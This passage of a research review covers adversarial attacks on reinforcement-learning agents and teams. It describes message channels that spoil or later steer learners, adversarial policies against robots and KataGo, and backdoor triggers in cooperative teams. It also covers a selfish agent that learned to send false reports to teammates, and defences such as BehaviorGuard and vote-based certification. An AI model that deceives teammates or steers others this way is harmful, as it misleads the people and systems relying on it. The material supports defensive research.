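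The researchers then paired each trained sender with ten new learners. For comparison, other learners received only zeros, or messages from a random rule that stayed fixed. Learners paired with the adversary did far worse than either comparison group, and those paired with the ally learned faster. All ten learners in a group had the same sender, so the results show that its effect was consistent across learners, but not how often training would produce an equally effective sender.

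In Pendulum, even the random rule improved learning. In Cartpole, the ally helped the learner more than a sender that passed on a fully trained agent's preferences. The learner apparently gained more from a convenient description of the state than from knowing what an expert would do.

To test whether the adversary caused interference, Lu and colleagues took the experience that Cartpole learners had gathered before mastering the task and divided it into ten groups by how long the attempt to balance the pole had lasted so far. For each group, they calculated the gradient update, the change that learning from that group would make to the network. Updates from early and late in an attempt pulled the network in conflicting directions with the adversary, but in similar directions with the ally.

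This is what interference would look like, but it does not prove that interference caused the poor results, since the learners had also had different experiences. The first proposition makes interference a more convincing explanation, because it implies that the adversary can do harm only through the function approximator.

### Why the learner ignored a more powerful adversary

Lu and colleagues also tried an adversary based on Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), a 2017 method that trains an adversary and a learner side by side. It could use only the message channel but had more power in other ways, since it could send random messages, change its rule during training, and practise against the learner's current policy. It still did less damage, because the learner eventually ignored the channel.

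Lu and colleagues attribute this to the adversary's short horizon, which left out how the learner's policy would change over time. When a message causes a mistake, the learner also learns to rely less on that input. The adversary trained on whole runs had to find messages that would still do harm after thousands of these corrections.

### Steering an agent after its training

In another set of experiments, the sender used one rule during training and a different one afterwards, to make the trained agent pursue the sender's assigned goal. For example, if the agent had learned to move a robot arm to a blue circle, the sender might have to make it reach for a yellow one. The sender had not encountered that particular agent before and had only one chance to control it. In Cartpole, Pendulum and Reacher, the sender did almost as well as a program that controlled the cart, pendulum or arm directly.

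The two propositions do not rule this out, because they assume the sender keeps to one rule. Training teaches the learner what to do when state s comes with the message f(s). An optimal policy can do anything when s comes with some other message, because that pairing never occurs during training.

The two-junction example shows how a sender that helps at first can later mislead the learner. When the sender shows 3 at A and −3 at B, the learner's weights settle at 1/19, −1/19 and 6/19. Its output is correct at both junctions, so its record would give a designer no cause for concern, but about 95% of that output comes from the sender's number. If the sender later shows −3 at A, the output there becomes −0.89 and the learner turns left instead of right.

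Lu and colleagues found a similar dependence in Pendulum. They trained ten agents with the adversary's messages and ten with random messages, then varied the message while holding the state fixed. The agents trained with the adversary changed their actions over a much wider range, and all ten responded in nearly the same way. That explains how the adversary could control an agent it had never encountered. Its influence during training mattered most in Reacher, where even an adversary that could train against the finished agent failed to gain full control if the agent had learned with random messages.

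Other attacks leave training alone and confront a finished agent with behaviour it has never seen.

### Channels that nobody guards

An adversary would do more damage by controlling an input that the agent needs. When Lu and colleagues let the adversary distort the true observations, performance fell much further, because it could make different states look alike. They describe a useless channel as the worst case for the adversary.

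Designers protect the inputs they consider important, so those they consider irrelevant are often the easiest for an attacker to reach. Easy access can make an attack on an irrelevant input more harmful on average, even if each success does less harm. Suppose that tampering with a car's camera would do 100 units of harm but succeeds one time in a thousand, while renting a billboard would do 5 units and always succeeds. The expected harm is 0.1 units from the camera and 5 from the billboard.

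The adversary can alter existing inputs instead of adding a new one. Lu and colleagues got similar results in Cartpole when the adversary altered the two numbers about the cart that Vischer and colleagues had found unnecessary. The adversary doesn't need to know which inputs are useless, since the attack also works on useful ones.

If a designer knows that an input is irrelevant, the safest course is to disconnect it, because any input a learner receives can influence the learner. Lu and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the task to find inputs that an outsider could control, then removing them before training. They also suggest checking a trained agent's inputs for unfamiliar values, which might reveal that a sender has changed its rule.

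### Why filters may keep the message

Researchers have developed several methods for automatically finding and removing irrelevant inputs. These methods mainly deal with distractors, which are useless inputs not designed to do harm.

Distractors can be very damaging. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) added them to six simulated control tasks without changing the tasks. One task was a harder version of Reacher whose true state is six numbers.

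| Distractors added | Score with all inputs | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 748 | 939 |
| 50 | 12 | 929 |
| 100 | 8 | 907 |

With only the six true numbers, the learner scored 925. In a walking task with 24 true numbers, the score held up with 50 distractors but fell by about half with 100. The damage therefore seems to depend on the ratio of distractors to useful inputs. *Dueling World Models* (2026) reports a related failure in a small grid world. As the number of distractors grew, a model could still represent the effect of the agent's own actions, but its predictions almost stopped depending on those actions.

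Liu and colleagues' filter has the agent act at random and keeps only the inputs that those actions affect. This works better than looking for correlations. If the time of day affects both what an agent does and how bright its camera image is, its actions will be correlated with the brightness even though they don't affect it. Choosing actions at random removes that correlation. Three filters that relied on correlations or on how much each input varied scored 13 or less on the harder Reacher task with 50 distractors.

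But this filter would probably keep an adversary's messages, although Liu and colleagues did not test it on any. The agent's actions change the state, which in turn changes the message. The filter reliably kept inputs even when only about 5% of their variation came from the agent's actions.

A filter that keeps only what an agent can influence could also discard messages that its team needs. In the game where two agents name the side a coin landed on, a listener who cannot see the coin needs the other agent's report. The filter would remove that report because the listener cannot affect how the coin falls.

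Many other methods assume that distractors have nothing to do with the task. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), a large comparison of learners meant to resist distraction, uses a model in which the noise evolves independently of the task's state. A message computed from the state does not fit this model. Lu and colleagues expect filters to struggle for the same reason, since the message carries true information about the task even though it is useless.

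A more promising approach is to keep only the information that a learner needs to predict its rewards and what it will need to know next. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method based on bisimulation, which groups together histories that, whatever the agent does, lead to the same rewards and have the same odds of leading to each group at the next step. Like Maskin and Tirole's payoff-relevant history, the coarsest such grouping leaves out every detail that makes no difference. The method had the highest average score on a standard set of control tasks with distracting images.

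In the ideal case, this would remove the adversary's message, since the state alone determines the group. However, Freed and colleagues point out that their theorems do not imply that the learner discards distractors, because a learner that remembers everything also satisfies them. The pressure to forget comes from the limited capacity of the learner's internal summary, which restricts how much information the learner keeps but not which input it comes from. If the message contains the pole's angle, the learner could take the angle from the message instead of its own sensor, and would perform well until the sender started to lie.

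### Planted triggers in teams

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a signal that makes a trained agent switch to harmful behaviour an attacker has built into it. Without the signal, the agent behaves normally. Attackers in this research usually have far more power than Lu and colleagues' sender, including control over the training data and rewards.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) test a defence against such attacks in *BehaviorGuard*. Their experiments include cooperative teams trained with two standard methods, QMIX and COMA, where particular visual textures are the trigger.

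| Condition | Games won, QMIX | Games won, COMA |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 99.1% | 95.1% |
| Trigger, no defence | 21.9% | 35.7% |
| Trigger, after retraining | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Trigger, with BehaviorGuard | 96.9% | 94.2% |

BehaviorGuard compares an agent's odds of choosing each action with records of normal behaviour, and if they differ for several steps in a row, it sometimes substitutes a normal action. Because it doesn't look for the trigger, it is useful against triggers that nobody has thought of, including sequences of ordinary moves by other agents. It had little effect on the teams' results when there was no trigger.

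The defence's main weakness is that it needs reliable records of normal behaviour, which may go out of date when teammates or opponents change. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested it against attackers who know about it and try to keep the agent's behaviour close to normal.

Yu and colleagues note that one poisoned agent can make a whole team fail, because the others depend on it to coordinate. So protecting most of the team may not be enough.

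### From one learner to a team

Lu and colleagues' experiments have one learner and no team, so they are not direct evidence about messages between teammates. The basic mechanism should carry over, because a neural network receives a teammate's message as additional numbers in its input. Research on teams gives some support. *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective* (2025) notes that redundant messages can harm learning. In *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025), agents picked up irrelevant information from teammates with different goals, and they did best when restricted in both whom they worked with and how far they could observe. Neither case involves an adversary, and the second result could have other explanations, since the restrictions also changed how the agents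 cooperated.

A team could be more vulnerable than a lone learner. The propositions assume that the learner sees the full state, so it loses nothing by ignoring the messages. A team member usually sees only part of the state and may need its teammates' messages to fill in the rest. It therefore cannot safely ignore them, and a false message can mislead it even if it has learned perfectly.

Teammates also tend to learn at the same time. *SACHI* (2026) explains that each agent's surroundings then seem to change as the others update their policies, which breaks an assumption behind the usual guarantees that learning will succeed. The second proposition depends on such a guarantee, so even a learner with a table loses its protection if the sender's rule keeps changing. With ten possible messages, it may have to learn the same right action ten times for each state.

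On the other hand, the adversary's task may be harder in a team. Lu and colleagues' sender saw the full state and trained on learners of the same kind as its target. A hostile teammate would usually see less and would have to predict how several agents would learn from one another. The failure of the RARL adversary suggests that a team could end up ignoring an attacker that reacts only to the team's current behaviour.

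## Wrestlers who do better when they cannot see the opponent

An adversary must be present during training to spoil an agent's learning, but a trained agent can be vulnerable too, even through information it needs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Policies* with simulated robots that wrestle, take penalty kicks and block each other's way. Some of these robots won far more often when the researchers hid their opponent from them.

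### The contests

The robots compete in pairs in a physics simulator. Each one observes the positions and speeds of its own joints, the forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. There are four games:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line, and a humanoid blocker wins if the runner fails.
- In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty and the other keeps goal.
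- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and the winner is the one still standing after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants has the same rules, but the robots have four legs.

An earlier research team had trained the robots by self-play against older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues used these robots as victims and trained a new opponent against each. An adversarial policy is one trained this way to make a particular victim fail. The adversary had unlimited games against the victim but no access to the inside of its network.

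The victim's policy never changed, so the adversary could treat the victim as part of the environment. Finding an adversarial policy was therefore an ordinary single-agent learning problem, with a reward for winning. Training the adversary took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim.

### Winning without contact

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker crumples to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. The runner falls over without being touched. This blocker wins 86% of games, while an ordinary blocker, which stands and fights, wins 47%.

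Lying down would immediately lose a sumo match, so the adversary in Sumo Humans kneels in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost just because the opponent was unlike any they had met in training. They tried one opponent that moved at random and another that went limp. In Kick and Defend, these opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the effect there. In the other games they won less than 1%, so the adversary must have learned particular postures that disrupt the victim's play.

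### Freezing the view

The researchers then "masked" the victim, the runner, by replacing its readings of the blocker's joints with fixed numbers that described a typical starting position. Whatever the blocker did, the runner saw it in that position. The runner could still sense its own body, including any collision, and the blocker's policy stayed the same.

| | Loses to an ordinary blocker | Loses to the adversary |
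|---|---|---|
| Normal runner | 47% | 86% |
| Masked runner | 78% | 1% |

Since hiding the adversary's posture was enough to defeat it, the adversary must have been winning through what the runner saw.

The table also shows that neither runner does better against both blockers, and neither blocker does better against both runners. The adversary does better than the ordinary blocker against the normal runner but worse against the masked one. Gleave and colleagues therefore advise caution with self-play, which works best when players who beat strong opponents also reliably beat weak ones.

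### When the mask is worth wearing

Suppose a share q of the blockers a runner meets are this adversary and the rest are ordinary. The expected loss rates are:

- normal runner: 0.47(1 − q) + 0.86q
- masked runner: 0.78(1 − q) + 0.01q

The mask raises the runner's loss rate by 31 percentage points against an ordinary blocker and lowers it by 85 against the adversary. The masked and normal runners lose equally often when the adversary's share of blockers is q = 31/(31 + 85), or about 27%. If one blocker in ten is the adversary, the normal runner loses 51% of its games and the masked runner 70%. If half are, the normal runner loses about 67% and the masked runner about 40%.

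This calculation assumes that the adversary carries on as before when the runner puts on the mask. Gleave and colleagues used the same adversary against both runners, so they did not test an attacker who knows about the mask. Such an attacker could at least get up and play like an ordinary blocker. The masked runner would then lose 78% of all its games, and the mask would be worth wearing only if q were above about 79%. The attacker could also train a new blocker against the masked runner, perhaps one that trips it up. If that blocker won at least 86% of its games, the mask would never be worth wearing.

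The runner might do better by secretly wearing the mask in only some of its games. If it wears the mask in about a third of them, it loses about 57% of the time to either blocker. An attacker with only these two blockers to choose from then gains nothing by switching. But a new blocker trained against this mixture might do better than both.

Gleave and colleagues also retrained the runner against a mixture of the adversary and the ordinary blocker. The retrained runner lost only about 10% of its games against the adversary and 57% against the ordinary blocker. On these figures, retraining works better than the mask unless roughly 70% or more of blockers are the adversary. However, a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had against the original runner. It still lay on the ground, but it won by tripping the runner, so the retrained runner may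 have been harder to confuse.

### Relevant information that does harm

The blocker's position is relevant information, unlike the useless messages that slowed a learner's training. A runner needs it to get past an ordinary blocker, and loses 31 points without it. But when the blocker is the adversary, the runner does better without it. What an agent should see therefore depends on whether the information is relevant, who controls it, and how the agent's policy responds to values it has rarely received.

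This is consistent with the proof that free information cannot lower the best attainable payoff. A runner with an ideal policy could watch a standing blocker and ignore one lying on the floor. Gleave and colleagues likewise contrast their runner with an idealised Bayesian agent, for which I. J. Good showed in 1967 that information never has negative value. Their runner had a single policy from an imperfect training process, and the extra observations let an attacker exploit the policy's flaws.

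They conclude that observing more improves an agent's performance in friendly surroundings but exposes it more in hostile ones. They also suspected that an agent becomes easier to attack as the adversary controls more of the numbers the agent observes. The adversary's posture accounts for 24 of these numbers in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, and the attack worked much less well on the ants. But four-legged robots are presumably also harder to topple, so this comparison is only weak evidence for their suspicion.

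In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) found the same kind of failure with far fewer inputs. A robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person walked on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The robot received an exact description of the whole situation in about a dozen numbers. The person could not touch the robot or the boxes, so the person's position was irrelevant to the task.

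The researchers trained five robots alongside a person who moved at random, and then trained three adversarial walkers against each robot. With the random walker, the robots scored close to the maximum of 6. With the most damaging adversary, a robot's average score fell by as much as 126%, to below zero, because robots lose points for wasted time. Typically, the adversary loitered near the edge of the map and the robot froze on its way to the second box. Some adversaries also worked on robots they had not been trained against, so an attacker may not need access to the target.

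This happened because the robots had not learned to ignore the person; the weights on the person's position never fell to zero. The random walker had stayed in a small part of the map, so training had hardly tested how the robots would respond to a person elsewhere. When Lim and Soh trained new robots with a person who walked in longer straight stretches and covered more ground, the robots averaged at least 5.2 against every adversary. These robots hadn't learned to ignore the person either. Lim and Soh suspect that these robots had seen enough positions to respond correctly to all of them, but doubt that training could cover every possibility in a more complex task.

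In the box-carrying task, a mask would cost nothing. In You Shall Not Pass, it costs 31 points whenever the blocker is ordinary.

### Can better players resist?

The humanoid robots were not very good at their games, so better players might have been harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested this on KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. The adversary, which loses to human amateurs, lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect in time. The adversary can win even when KataGo searches ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to carry out this "cyclic" attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs with it.

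Masking is no use in Go, because nobody can play without seeing the opponent's stones. The only remedy is a policy that handles those stones properly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of producing such a policy.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence, adding positions from the known attack to the program's training. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training against the new version, the adversary won 92% of games with only a slight variation on its old strategy. That further training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

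The second method was an arms race, in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but it lost 81% of games to a new adversary that had trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. When the defender searched 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, it lost only 4% of games to this new adversary. The adversary from the last round still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

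The third method replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. A KataGo developer notes in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about this research, that this attack and the separately trained adversary's attack are both still cyclic attacks.

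Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little computing. In their arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The wrestlers' results fit this finding, since the mask and the retraining both worked well against the original adversary but failed against opponents that could adapt.

These results may not apply to the newest programs. KataGo's developers began switching its main training run to transformers in August 2026, and report that the new networks are stronger and more efficient. They mention no tests against adversaries in their announcements. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to a cyclic attack, so the switch alone is no reason to think the problem is gone.

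An attacker can also control bystanders instead of the opponent, as *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows in games with several parties. Victims retrained against three of these bystanders were still vulnerable after the attacker retrained the bystanders and changed their number.

### What carries over to teams

In all these contests except the box-carrying task, one side's win is the other's loss. A player who follows an equilibrium policy in such a game is guaranteed a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a collapse against an adversary means the player's policy is flawed. Gleave and colleagues chose competitive games partly for this reason. They point out that even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task such as driving. A careful driver who keeps left can still be hit by someone who swerves on purpose.

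An adversary that simply minimises a team's reward teaches its partner little, because it can do so just by not helping. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) rules this out by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. The paper uses this method to attack a cook in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen. The cook scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the partner the method found. Its policy depended on both agents moving clockwise around the kitchen, but this partner went anticlockwise, so they stood blocking each other's way.

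A mask would not solve this problem, because a cook that cannot see its partner will still bump into it. Lauffer and colleagues also tested a game in which two agents earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour, and neither can see where the other is. An agent trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training but only 0.16 with one adversarial partner. In another version, two agents that had trained to collect different colours noticed the mismatch because they could see each other, and then gathered a matching coin for part of the reward. Training against adversarial partners also helped. An agent trained this way without a view of its partner scored 0.93 in training and at least 0.84 under two kinds of attack.

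The break-even rule also applies to teams. If an input gives a benefit b when its source is honest and does harm h when its source is hostile, removing it helps on average once the hostile share exceeds b/(b + h). When one agent tells its partner how a coin landed, an honest report raises the team's expected score by 1/2 and a reversed one lowers it by 1/2, so ignoring the reports beats trusting them only if more than half are reversed. The runner's threshold was 27% because seeing its opponent did much more harm under attack than good otherwise. Teammates usually depend on what they learn from each other, which makes b large and weakens the case for masking.

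A team can also give each member's information less weight without removing any of it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of language models that had to agree on a ranking of items, such as supplies for surviving on the Moon. Even when one member received the worst possible ranking and was told to sabotage the result, the teams did almost as well as before. The paper proposes that this happened because teams seeking consensus dilute any view far from the rest. The same tendency kept them from making full use of a member who knew the right answer.

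## Robot teams that choose which messages to send and which to trust

When a robot hears from several teammates, the accurate reports can outweigh a bad one. But a radio link often cannot carry every report, so designers train robots to send only what their teammates need. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026), for example, starts from the problem that detailed maps sent between self-driving cars may exceed the capacity of practical vehicle radios. A team therefore has to save bandwidth while still sending each robot enough reports to detect a false one.

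### Sending only what changes a teammate's action

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, trained teams whose members mostly act alone and occasionally send messages. Their method, NDQ, trains the whole team for reward as usual, and also trains agent i's messages to maximise

Σⱼ [ I(Aⱼ; Mᵢⱼ | Tⱼ, M₋ᵢⱼ) − β H(Mᵢⱼ) ].

The sum runs over the teammates j. Mᵢⱼ is the message from i to j, Aⱼ is j's action, Tⱼ is what j itself has seen and done, and M₋ᵢⱼ stands for the messages j receives from teammates other than i. The first term, mutual information, measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about j's action, given everything else j knows. The second term is the entropy of the message, roughly the average number of bits needed to send it, and β is the penalty per bit.

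A computer can't calculate the first term exactly, so NDQ optimises an approximation. Training pushes every number in a message towards zero unless the number helps the receiver choose an action. After training, the agent leaves out the numbers that stay near zero, which may shorten a message or remove it altogether.

One of the test tasks has three sensors in a row. Sensors 1 and 2 can scan area 1, which always contains a target. Sensors 2 and 3 can scan area 2, which contains a target half the time. Locating a target takes two sensors and earns 20 in area 1 or 30 in area 2, and each scan costs 5. When area 2 has a target, sensors 2 and 3 should scan it while sensor 1 stays off, which earns 20 after scanning costs. Otherwise sensors 1 and 2 should scan area 1, which earns 10. The best possible average is therefore 15.

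Sensor 1 can't see area 2. Without messages, its best strategy is to scan every time, which reduces the reward by 5 whenever the others are busy in area 2. The average reward is then 12.5 per step, the same as QMIX, a method without messages, reached in training. Telling sensor 1 about area 2 can therefore raise the average by 2.5 per step.

Sensors 2 and 3 could both send information to sensor 1. When Wang and colleagues set β to 0.001, sensor 3 sent sensor 1 a single number and no other pair communicated. With β at 1, no sensor sent anything. With β at 0.00001, sensors 2 and 3 both reported to sensor 1, which the researchers call redundant.

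The formula shows why one report is dropped. Once sensor 1 has either report, the other adds nothing, so its mutual information is zero. Either report can therefore be dropped alone, but the team would lose 2.5 if both were. Milch and Koller's edge removal avoids this mistake by rechecking the graph after each deletion.

In another task, two agents started at random positions and had to reach a goal at the same moment. QMIX's agents lost about half the games. NDQ's agents learned to wait next to the goal, repeat a short signal until the other replied, and then step forward together. They won every game, even after the researchers removed 80% of the message content.

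The larger test used battles in the video game StarCraft II, with each unit's range of sight cut from 9 to 2 so that the units had more to tell each other. On six maps, NDQ won almost as often after dropping 80% of its messages, but much less often after dropping all of them. A rival method that ranked messages by the receiver's attention to them did far worse after the same 80% cut, so a team's choice of which messages to drop matters.

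NDQ's first term measures the amount of information in a message, not its value, so a message that settles which of two equally good routes a robot takes can score as highly as one that prevents a collision. NDQ also trains the messages to increase reward, which should partly correct this.

### The information bottleneck

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, started from the physical limits of the radio channel. A noiseless channel with a bandwidth of B hertz and K signal levels carries at most 2B log₂ K bits per second. If the agents together send n messages per second, each message can use at most (2B log₂ K)/n bits on average. With 1,000 hertz, two signal levels and ten messages per second, the limit is 200 bits per message.

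The more predictable a message is, the fewer bits it needs on average. A robot that is equally likely to report "found something" or "nothing new" needs one bit per message. If it reports "nothing new" 99% of the time, efficient coding can reduce the average to about 0.08 bits. Robots with limited bandwidth therefore need messages with low entropy.

Their method, IMAC, trains each agent to maximise

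E[Qᵢ] − β I(Xᵢ; Mᵢ),

where E[Qᵢ] is the reward the agent expects, Xᵢ is everything it sees and hears before sending, and Mᵢ is its message. This is an information bottleneck, a 1999 idea of Naftali Tishby and others: squeeze the input through a narrow summary that keeps only what is useful for the task. NDQ rewards a message for what it tells the receiver about its action. IMAC charges for what the message reveals about the sender's input, and leaves it to the reward to show whether the message was worth the price.

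Rundong Wang and colleagues found that a moderate bandwidth limit worked best. A tighter limit lost useful information, and a looser one let through redundant information that slowed learning. In a chasing game, IMAC's predators scored highest against four of the five kinds of prey. In StarCraft II, a team using IMAC started no better than a team with unlimited communication but ended up better. This fits the earlier evidence that useless inputs can hold back a learner. The researchers report rewards under tight limits, but not how much bandwidth IMAC saved overall.

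### Recent savings

*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) adds two components to the information bottleneck. A gate controls whether a robot sends a message, and an encoder replaces each message with the nearest of 16 learned code words, so a message takes four bits. Farooq and Iqbal tested this on four simulated robots that searched a 20-by-20 grid for targets, each seeing a five-by-five area around it.

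| What the robots send | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.8% | 0 |
| Code words at random times | 22.1% | 1,400 |
| Messages on a fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Bottleneck messages without code words or a gate | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Messages weighted by attention | 31.5% | 2,200 |
| Everything they observe | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Code words when the gate opens | 38.8% | 800 |

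The gated robots used 71% fewer bits than robots that shared everything, sending about 15 messages in the three steps around the discovery of a target and almost none during routine travel. The improvement in success is less certain than the reduction in communication. Robots that shared everything succeeded 36.1% of the time when Farooq and Iqbal gave them a network as large as their own method's, which narrowed the gap to under three points.

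The test was also limited to a single artificial world, and even the best four-robot team failed in most episodes. Teams of eight succeeded only 31.8% of the time and needed about 2,100 bits. Cutting communication to 200 bits per episode reduced the four-robot team's success rate to 18.9%.

Researchers working on self-driving cars face the same choice with much larger messages. *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) describes two main approaches. A car can ask the others for what it is missing, or all the cars can compress what they send. *Rate-Distortion Optimized Communication for Collaborative Perception* (2025) combines parts of both. It uses short codes for the features that matter most to the task and estimates how redundant each message is, so that a car sends only what adds information.

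*Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* argues that requesting information takes time, and that when cars send only selected areas, the others receive nothing about the rest of the scene. In its method, each car therefore sends a coarse picture of the whole scene and fine detail for a few places, all within a few kilobytes. Neighbouring cars' coarse pictures would presumably overlap, so this method may keep some of the redundancy that the other methods remove.

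### A teammate with its own goal

All these methods assume that the sender is honest. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when it isn't. They trained a team to cooperate, then replaced one member with an agent trained to maximize only its own reward. The others kept their old policies while the new agent learned how to act and what to send.

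In two of the tasks, six agents spread out to cover an area, and each earned a reward for entering a cell that no agent had visited. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own destinations without blocking each other. The table gives the average return per agent.

| | Coverage | Coverage of one side | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
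| Cooperative team with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Teammates of a selfish agent that sends nothing | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Teammates of a selfish agent that sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| The same teammates after retraining | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Selfish agent that sends nothing | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Selfish agent that sends messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Selfish agent after its teammates retrain | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

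The selfish agent's messages caused most of the harm. In all three tasks, its teammates earned less on average than a cooperative team that never communicated. The selfish agent roughly doubled or tripled its own return by sending messages.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's surroundings from its messages, to find out what the selfish agent was sending. In the first task, the reconstructions scored 0.82 for cooperative agents, where 1 is perfect, and 0.29 for the selfish one. The selfish agent misreported which cells it had covered, which corrupted its teammates' maps.

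The selfish agent learned to lie, without any reward for lying itself, because its teammates' mistakes left more for it to collect. When the researchers separated the agents so they no longer competed for the same cells, the selfish agent gained nothing from its messages.

Retraining restored most of what the team had lost, and the selfish agent then did worse than if it had kept quiet. The researchers did not train both sides together, leaving that to future work. The wrestlers and Go programs that recovered against a known opponent often lost again to a new one, so this recovery is weak evidence that the team could resist a liar who keeps adapting.

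### Misleading a team without false messages

An agent's visible behaviour also carries information to its teammates. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), one team member misleads the rest purely by how it acts, so checking messages would not stop it. It learns this behaviour in simulation and can't alter its teammates' observations or inspect their networks. Li and colleagues report success in StarCraft II and in simulated robot bodies controlled by several agents, and claim the first successful attack of this kind on a swarm of real robots.

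They also point out that mutual information is a problematic measure of influence because it is the same in both directions. It can be high because the attacker is following the team, but the aim is to measure how much the team is following the attacker.

Honest teammates can also fail if they receive slightly different information about the same scene. Suppose two robots have agreed to attack the weaker of two enemies, whose health values are 0.50 and 0.52. If both robots misread the second value as 0.48, they both attack that enemy and lose almost nothing. If only one robot misreads it, they attack different enemies. The error is the same size in both cases, but in the second the agreed rule no longer coordinates their attacks.

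Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested an attacker who exploits this weakness by trying to make the agents' observations disagree. The attacker can slightly change what deployed agents observe, but does not know their policies or actions. They report serious losses across 22 tasks from an attacker who had recorded only 1,000 samples of the agents' observations, where earlier methods needed millions. They also tested an attacker who had recorded nothing.

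What one agent sees normally helps to predict what its teammates see. Agents could therefore detect tampering by comparing their accounts, but only if they have enough bandwidth to send accounts that overlap.

### Outvoting false messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, propose a defence that relies on such overlap. It comes with a guarantee that holds whatever the false messages contain. During training, an agent acts on its own observations and on k messages picked at random from those it receives. Once in use, it does the following at each step:

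1. It forms every possible group of k messages.
2. It works out which action it would take on the basis of each group.
3. It takes the action that the most groups favour. If its actions are numbers, such as speeds, it takes the median.

Suppose an agent receives nine messages and two are false.

| Messages per group (k) | Groups | Groups with no false message | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
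| 2 | 36 | 21 | 58% |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 42% |

Larger groups give the agent more information but are more likely to include a lie. When actions are numbers, the guarantee requires more than half the groups to contain no lies, so the group size k can be at most 2.

To see why, suppose the agent sorts 36 suggested speeds from lowest to highest. Even if the 15 groups that contain a lie all produce absurd speeds, the two middle speeds, the 18th and 19th, must fall within the range of the 21 clean suggestions. With groups of three, 49 of the 84 suggestions could be absurd, which is enough to make the two middle speeds absurd too.

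When the agent has to choose among separate actions, such as left, right and stop, it is not enough for most groups to be clean. The 21 clean groups might split 10, 6 and 5 among three actions, and a fourth action could then win with the votes of the other 15. Sun and colleagues therefore require the winning action to have more votes than there are groups containing a false message. With k = 2, it needs at least 16 of the 36 votes, so at least one clean group must have voted for it. The agent can check the vote count at each step without knowing which messages are false.

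The researchers tested the defence with k = 2 on nine agents gathering food and on ten distributors managing stock. With one or two false senders, the defended agents earned about as much as with none. Undefended agents and agents that had trained against an attacker earned much less, and some of these earned less than agents that received no messages. With three false senders, the guarantee no longer applied, but the defended agents still did better than the others.

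Checking every group can take a lot of computing when there are many messages. The agent can check a random sample of the groups instead, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. In the food task, checking even one random pair of messages worked much better than no defence.

### What the guarantee assumes

The designer has to know the maximum number of messages that could be false, and that number must be less than half the total. Knowing the number of liars may not be enough, because one liar could corrupt several messages. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's teams, information travels through several agents, so an honest agent may unknowingly pass on a lie.

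The guarantee also assumes that the agent's own observations are sound and that the other agents follow fixed policies, so it doesn't cover a teammate that misleads through its actions or an attacker who alters those observations.

When the agent chooses among separate actions, its total reward under attack is guaranteed to be at least what it would earn with the worst possible choice of k honest messages at every step. That minimum could be very low if a few messages matter much more than the rest.

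For numerical actions, the guarantee allows a further loss of up to

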